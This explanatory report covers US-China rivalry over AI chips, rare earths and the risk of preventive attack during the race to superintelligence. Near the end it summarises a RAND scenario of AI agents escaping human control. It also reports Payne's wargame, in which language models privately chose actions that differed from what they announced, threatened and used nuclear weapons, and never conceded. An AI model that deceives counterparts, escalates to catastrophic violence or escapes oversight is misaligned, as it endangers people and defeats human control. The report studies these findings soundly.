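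Congress was pressing for tighter controls. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

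China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November it extended the expiring suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) suggests Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip restrictions went further.

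### What each side can withhold

The two countries' chokepoints differ most in how quickly they do damage. A car factory stops within weeks if it runs out of magnets, while a country that can't buy the best AI chips can keep using the ones it has and falls behind over several years.

Suppose that losing Chinese magnets costs the United States 5 a month, starting in the second month and ending after three years, when other suppliers are ready. Suppose also that losing American chips costs China 2 a month for ten years.

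| | Loss in the first year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States, without magnets | 55 | 175 |
| China, without chips | 24 | 240 |

China loses more in total, but in the first year the United States loses more than twice as much as China. A president who faces an election within a year or two has a strong reason to settle early. This may explain why China's threat worked in 2025 even though China also depended on American technology.

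How long China keeps this advantage depends on how quickly other countries can replace its supplies. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China interrupted rare-earth shipments to it in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, compared with more than 200,000 tonnes in China, but its largest plant will not start operating until 2028.

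The minimum price matters because Chinese producers drove out most of their competitors with low prices, and could do so again whenever a new mine opened. Without it, a private investor would bear that risk alone. Stockpiles are quicker to build than mines, and in February 2026 the Trump administration announced one worth about $12 billion.

Gallium may be harder to replace in the short term, because China still produces 99 percent of the world's supply in its basic form, according to the Straits Times. China also produces about 80 percent of natural graphite, which is used in batteries.

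Rare earths changed American choices in at least two ways. The Trump administration withdrew or suspended restrictions it had described as necessary for security, including those on chip-design software and on subsidiaries of listed companies, and it became more cautious about imposing new ones. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint theory explains why each country had the power to pressure the other, but it explains less about what happens when both have that power. Here, each government became more willing to suspend its restrictions but kept the means to restore them.

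### China as the leading power

China leads in batteries and mineral processing, and the United States is trying to catch up. Chinese policy in these industries resembles British and American policy in industries where they led. China banned exports of some rare-earth processing and magnet-making technology in December 2023. In July 2025 it began to require licences to export technology for making the main materials in lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheap type common in electric cars. The limits it announced in October 2025 also covered high-performance batteries and artificial graphite, but the truce suspended them.

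China has also tried to keep skilled people at home, as Britain did from 1719. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese officials had asked rare-earth companies for lists of employees with technical knowledge, to make sure those employees did not take secrets abroad. Most of the world's experienced rare-earth engineers work in China, so its effort may succeed for longer than Britain's laws did.

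The lithium iron phosphate battery illustrates Ding's argument that invention is not enough. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas developed it in the 1990s, but Chinese companies learned to make it cheaply in enormous numbers. They are now building factories in Europe and licensing their methods to foreign carmakers, including Ford. Gilpin described American companies doing the same in the 1960s. The Chinese government can now decide which methods its companies may take abroad, a power the American government seldom used over its companies' foreign factories at the time.

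China faces the same difficulty with minerals as the United States does with chips. Every interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to pay more for a supplier elsewhere. Customers tolerated dependence on China partly because its materials were cheap and arrived on time. A short interruption followed by a truce may therefore serve China better than a long embargo, which would lead buyers to fund its competitors' factories.

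### How large the gap is

American denial should have had its greatest effect on chips, and the gap between American and Chinese chips is very wide. McGuire, the former White House official, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow. Huawei could not make up the difference by producing more chips, because its total output of AI computing power in 2026 would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

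The gap in AI models is much smaller. Epoch AI, an American research group, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Best models | China about 7 months behind on average, with gaps of 4 to 14 months (Epoch AI, January 2026) |
| Best chip | Nvidia's about 5 times as powerful as Huawei's (McGuire, December 2025) |
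| Chip production | Huawei about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 (McGuire) |
| Large AI computing clusters | 75 percent of capacity in the United States, 15 percent in China (Epoch AI, 2025) |

The last estimate comes from a sample that covers only part of the world's AI computers. The estimate also counts machines by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

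A wide gap in computing power can produce a short delay in models because the technology is improving so fast. Suppose American companies have five times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Suppose also that the computing power used to train the best models grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods make each unit of it three times as effective each year. These rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If Chinese companies learn the new methods at once, they are behind by the time it takes to grow fivefold:

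ln 5 / ln 13.5 = 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months

This is close to the average gap that Epoch AI found. The same method gives a rough idea of what the November 2026 rule could achieve. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation cited by the Straits Times, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented overseas and another 7 percent would come from smuggled chips. If the United States stopped both completely, Chinese companies would have about 60 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have. A fivefold American advantage would become just over eightfold, and the delay would grow to just under ten months.

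Two or three additional months is a short delay for the most ambitious US attempt to deny technology to a rival since CoCom. Enforcement will be imperfect, so the actual delay may be shorter. It would be longer if Chinese companies learned new methods more slowly, but they have several ways to learn them. One is to train their models on the answers of rival models, which chip controls cannot prevent. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with its models.

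The calculation also leaves out a benefit of denial. Computing power determines both how good a model is and how many people and businesses can use it. A country with eight times the computing power can run about eight times as much AI work with models of the same efficiency. If wide adoption matters as much as Ding believes, that extra capacity could be worth more to the United States than a few months' lead in the best model. A shortage of computing power would also give Chinese companies a reason to concentrate on models that need fewer chips.

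### Accommodation, bargaining or division at home

One reading of these two years is that the United States began to accommodate China. It sold more powerful chips, suspended new restrictions and spoke of a stable relationship between two major countries. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Reuters that China had gained strategic space, including a looser technology embargo and a softer American position on Taiwan, and that the United States had gained nothing strategically.

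Both governments may instead have been bargaining for temporary advantage. Yuan (2026), in *The Illusion of the Grand Bargain*, describes the May summit as a clash between American transactional diplomacy and Chinese patience. Trump had often threatened or imposed technology restrictions before meeting Chinese officials. A two-month truce also looks more like a pause than a settlement.

American policy may instead have reflected whichever domestic group was winning at the time. Nvidia wanted sales, the Treasury wanted a share of the revenue, and members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter controls. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) expected American technology executives to use the Shenzhen gathering to press for more lenient treatment.

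What the United States received for each concession helps to distinguish these readings.

| American concession | What the United States received |
|---|---|
| Lifted curbs on chip-design software and released the H20, summer 2025 | More Chinese licences for magnets; 15 percent of H20 revenue |
| Suspended the rule on subsidiaries, November 2025 | Suspension of China's October controls and its gallium ban |
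| Allowed H200 sales, December 2025 | 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia, and no announced concession from China |

The concessions of summer and autumn 2025 fit the bargaining explanation well, since China gave something comparable in return. The H200 decision does not, because the United States asked China for nothing in exchange. Nvidia's interests explain it better. The rule of November 2026 is also hard to explain as bargaining. China had done nothing new to provoke it, and in Shenzhen the United States did not offer to withdraw it. The rule followed a domestic scandal and an election defeat for Trump's party, and the Treasury wrote it, bypassing the department in charge.

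Accommodation describes some results of American policy but probably not its aim. Britain yielded claims to the United States around 1900 and did not reassert them, whereas the Trump administration kept the power to reimpose nearly everything it suspended. It was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Trump's lobbying helped bring Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive within about two weeks of his resignation, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called a huge victory for China. The Chinese government would have found evidence of both American friendliness and hostility in the same month.

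Divided government makes the commitment problem worse. Xi could reach an understanding with Trump, but Trump could not promise that the Treasury or Congress would respect it.

### Rejuvenation and second rank

Gilpin would have looked for a solution in new investment at home, and by that standard the record of 2025 and 2026 was mixed. The largest American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, which is the kind of shift into a new industry he had in mind. The government raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent and took about a 10 percent stake in Intel. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a shared AI system for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission.

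Other policies worked against rejuvenation. The administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress cut it by only about 3 percent. In September 2025 the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled foreign workers. Both Ding and the National Academies panel of 1987 had warned against turning away people who add to American research. Private investment also went mainly into a single technology. Gilpin's theory does not imply that the next cluster of innovations will be the one investors have chosen.

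Some writers, including the former Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani, think the United States should prepare to be second. Mahbubani has argued for years that China's economy will probably become the largest, partly because its population is much larger than America's, and that Americans should plan for this openly. He often cites a 2003 speech in which Bill Clinton said the United States should build rules and habits it would want to live under once it was no longer the only superpower.

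Critics of this argument reply that China would not keep to the rules once it was strong enough to break them, which is the commitment problem again. They also doubt that Chinese leadership is inevitable. China's population is shrinking, and Brands and Beckley think its power is already near its peak. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 took a position between the two. It rejected world domination as an American goal but said the United States must prevent anyone else from achieving it.

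A country that ranks second in total output need not rank second in every technology. The United States is already behind in batteries and rare-earth processing and well ahead in AI chips, and both could remain true for decades. Mahbubani's proposal also depends on institutions that both countries accept, and the United States has weakened one of the most important, the World Trade Organization. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States refuses to approve new judges, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

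## Advanced AI and the risk of preventive attack, 2025 and 2026

Chip controls and truces are ways to manage a gradual change in power. Some researchers expect AI to change the balance of power so quickly that governments would consider an attack to prevent that change. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and with superintelligence, which would do it far better than people.

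The main reason to expect fast change is that AI can help with AI research, so each system speeds up work on the next. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that this could fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a seven-month lead, about the average American lead over China since 2023, would equal nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a forecast that a century of technological progress is likely to happen within a single decade unless countries agree to slow down.

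Industrial growth is much slower. If a challenger's economy grows by 7% a year and the leader's grows by 2%, the challenger needs more than fourteen years to double its size relative to the leader. Sudden shifts in power are harder to bargain over than gradual ones, so AI that did what these researchers expect would be more likely to cause preventive war than cotton, steel or memory chips were.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt this forecast. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production, so even if an AI system designed a better missile in a day, factories might need years to build it in large numbers. They also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But a government may attack because of what it expects, even if the expectation is wrong.

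### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in March 2025 that America's rivals would not let such a programme finish.

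Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the leading country tries to build superintelligence, its rival has a reason to stop the project. If the leading country controls the superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone. The rival also has the means to stop the project, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide and easier to damage than to protect. If every government knows this, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

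The threatened sabotage could take increasingly serious forms:

- spying on the rival's AI projects
- covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training of a new system
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities against other targets

They thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To contain disputes, they recommended that governments explain to each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that threaten other states, and develop ways to inspect each other's work.

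The United States leads in AI, so China would be the more likely attacker. This reverses the case Gilpin had in mind, in which a dominant power attacks a challenger. China would still have a preventive motive, because even if it were gaining on the United States in total output, it could expect to lose most of its power if American companies built superintelligence. If a Chinese project moved ahead, the United States would become the more likely attacker.

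Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, assessed the proposal in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr later argued for restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the proposal. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Under the proposal, it threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, so it must judge when the rival's research has become too dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI systems as they count missiles or planes, and that tests of what AI can do are often unreliable. A government might strike a harmless project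 or notice a dangerous one too late.

Sabotage may also achieve only a short delay. Suppose the leader is twelve months from superintelligence and its rival is nineteen months away. An attack that delays the leader by four months leaves it three months ahead, so the rival has to attack again. If the second attack causes another four-month delay, the rival is a month ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to sabotage the rival. Meanwhile, both have a reason to spread their computers across many hidden sites, which makes the next attack harder to limit.

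Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay in AI Frontiers. They argue that the danger comes from building superintelligence, and that governments that feared for their survival would consider sabotage even without the proposal. In their view, agreed limits and other stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. They are probably right that the motive for sabotage does not depend on the proposal. But a government that prepares to disable its rival's data centres gives that rival a new reason to fear it, so the preparations could make a crisis worse.

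### When war is more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a much less alarming conclusion, that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They assume rapid progress towards AGI, set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely, and apply them to AGI. They use three scenarios to examine how pressure to act early could lead to war. They also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

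The two-period formula for preventive war, in which war follows if 2p_H − p_L minus the joint costs exceeds 1, suggests a reason for the second finding. A state that already has AGI may be able to win easily for a short time, until its rival catches up. The state without AGI has more to fear and may be desperate, but it has no such advantage.

| Reason for attacking | Chance of winning now (p_H) | Chance of winning later (p_L) | Joint costs | Result of formula | Outcome |
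|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a rival's monopoly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Peace |
| Preserve a monopoly | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | War |
| Preserve a monopoly against a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | Peace |

The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the losses a war would bring. The American monopoly on atomic bombs ended in 1949 without a preventive war, which supports the view that war is unlikely even when a state has a monopoly to lose.

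In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and Demelash's work at the low end of estimates of preventive conflict and Hendrycks and colleagues' at the high end. The two groups are partly estimating different things, war and sabotage. A cyberattack that ruins a training run costs far less than a war, and a government may hope that nobody can prove who did it. Sabotage could therefore become common even if war remained unlikely.

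### Whether nuclear deterrence survives

Much of the disagreement depends on whether advanced AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers for an attacker to destroy, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The country leading in AI could then threaten a nuclear-armed rival without fearing for its own cities.

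James Fearon, whose 1995 model explained why a declining state might attack, wrote a chapter called "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution" for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, such as building more missiles, adding decoys or moving its launchers more often.

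*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, sets out a similar view. Even a state with a huge lead in AI cannot impose its will on a rival that can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike. AI would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate before its economic or conventional military benefits could bring total dominance.

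The attacker needs near-perfect success. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and the attacker has a 95% chance of stopping each one, either on the ground or in flight. On average five missiles would still get through, and the chance of stopping all of them is about 0.6%. With a 99% chance of stopping each missile, the chance of stopping them all would still be only about 37%. This calculation assumes that stopping one missile doesn't change the odds of stopping another, but a cyberattack that disabled the whole command system could stop every missile at once, and that is harder to rule out.

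If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack an American AI project, because its nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest. But that would reassure its leaders only if they believed it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Nuclear weapons also do little to protect a country's industries or its political influence, so a rival's lead in AI could still seriously harm both.

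### Demonstrating restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In February 2026 Patell and Guest examined how the United States might credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming power. They call the feared misuse of that power "trampling". They argue only that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, not that it is the best one.

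The commitment problem is severe here. Governments usually make promises credible by arranging to suffer some loss, such as damage to their reputation, if they break them. A government that expected to dominate the world might accept almost any such loss, and an aggressive one could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government makes a sincere promise but later changes its mind or loses office. Such great power might itself make leaders more aggressive.

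| Measure | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | The reward could be larger, and American voters might not object |
| Rules for AI systems | Developers would instruct AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | Rivals would need to check the rules and know that nobody could change them |
| Limits on officials | New procedures would restrict how the government could use powerful AI | A later government could remove them |
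| "Foreclosure guarantees" | They would make trampling very difficult or impossible | Some depend on technologies that do not exist |

Restraint looks more practical if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to get it, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. They would put the overall danger at 10%. If they would risk war only to avoid a danger above 8%, the United States would not need to remove their suspicion entirely, because lowering the 40% to 30% would reduce the overall danger to 7.5%. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise of restraint has to last only until then.

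American companies, not the government, are building the most advanced AI, but Patell and Guest argue that foreign governments may not see much difference. They point out that the US government already buys AI from these companies for military use. They also cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

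### Resilience

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, depends much less on a rival's trust in the United States than restraint does. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

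The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower put missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a first strike. A government that knows it can absorb an attack does not have to act on every warning. Similarly, if the United States could withstand a rival's sudden lead in AI, it would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres. A rival would also gain less from sabotaging American ones.

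Resilience conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. A country that protects its data centres against sabotage weakens its rival's threat to stop a bid for dominance. The rival might feel safer if it could protect itself too, but otherwise it might consider a more violent attack or act before the defences were ready. Resilience is therefore safest if both countries have it. It is also the more useful policy if superintelligence takes longer than expected, because protected data centres and better cyber defences are worth having anyway.

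### What would make cooperation possible

The United States and China could also agree to develop AI more carefully. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models that choice. In the model, each of two countries either develops AI at a normal pace or races, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one races, the careful country's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either races, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe is greater.

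A country gains from racing against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the left-hand side is 2.

| Shared cost of racing (c) | Both careful | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 each |
| 3 | 6 each | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 each |

If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, although both would be better off if both were careful than if both raced. If c is 3, neither gains by being the first to race, so an agreement can hold. But each will still race if it expects the other to, because it will suffer the shared cost anyway. In this example, a country should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful too.

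In November 2026, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is rational only if the shared danger is large enough and each country has good reason to trust the other.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one country breaks the agreement, its rival races in every later round. Suppose c is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and that in each round without AGI a country gets 2 if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. An agreement can then hold if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below half. If the chance is higher, too few rounds are likely to remain to punish a cheat. The agreement is therefore most likely to fail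 when AGI is close, which is also when it matters most.

Both countries must also be able to detect cheating. The dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 might help. Lonergan (2026) considers the prospects for building such confidence in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* But it is much easier to count missile silos than to tell whether a company has cut back on safety work.

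In the model, the two countries are identical and agree about the risks. As Abraham and colleagues note, China may care more about using AI widely than about inventing it. If so, it has less to gain from racing to be first. The model also leaves out sabotage and war.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds both. In his basic model, the United States and China would have the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Repeated play, the prospect of powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. In both RAND papers, therefore, cooperation depends on how dangerous governments think a race is, and they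 cannot determine the actual danger from a model.

### Exercises and simulations

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. In the scenario, they first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

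Participants often wanted to invest more and relax energy regulations, which is Gilpin's preferred response of innovating at home. They disagreed about China. Those who believed AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and whether the advantage would last.

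RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes another scenario in the series, which began with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Participants most urgently needed to find out who or what was responsible. The same problem would arise under mutual assured AI malfunction. A government whose data centres failed might not know whether a rival had sabotaged them, its own AI had damaged them, or the equipment had broken.

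These exercises are better at revealing what officials would need to know than at predicting what they would do. The participants risked nothing, had little time, and responded to a crisis that RAND had written. They represented only the American side, so no Chinese team could make an offer or a threat.

*Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes a board game that includes several governments as well as AI companies. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, which is the kind of attack Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But the game is weak evidence of how real governments would act, since players can start a war out of curiosity without suffering its consequences.

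In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), which played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some games, a declining power faced a rising one.

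In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats, and each of the three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games it played. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. In one game Claude, playing the established power, wrote, "As the declining hegemon, I cannot afford to appear weak."

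In every game about a power transition, Payne found talk of closing windows of opportunity and of acting before the balance shifted. He considers this support for power transition theory, but it is weak support because the instructions contained some of that reasoning. In one of these games, Claude's output cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. Language models also learn from books and articles, including many about declining powers and preventive war, so their output may repeat what scholars have written without showing how real leaders behave.

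By contrast, most of the declining great powers in MacDonald and Parent's historical study retrenched. Payne also cites research by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The game's design probably affected the results too. Every game had a winner, while many real crises end in a compromise. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because it became far more willing to escalate as time ran out. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a separate wargame in which AI players faced a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes such escalation. The answer matters most to governments that plan to use these systems as advisers in a crisis.
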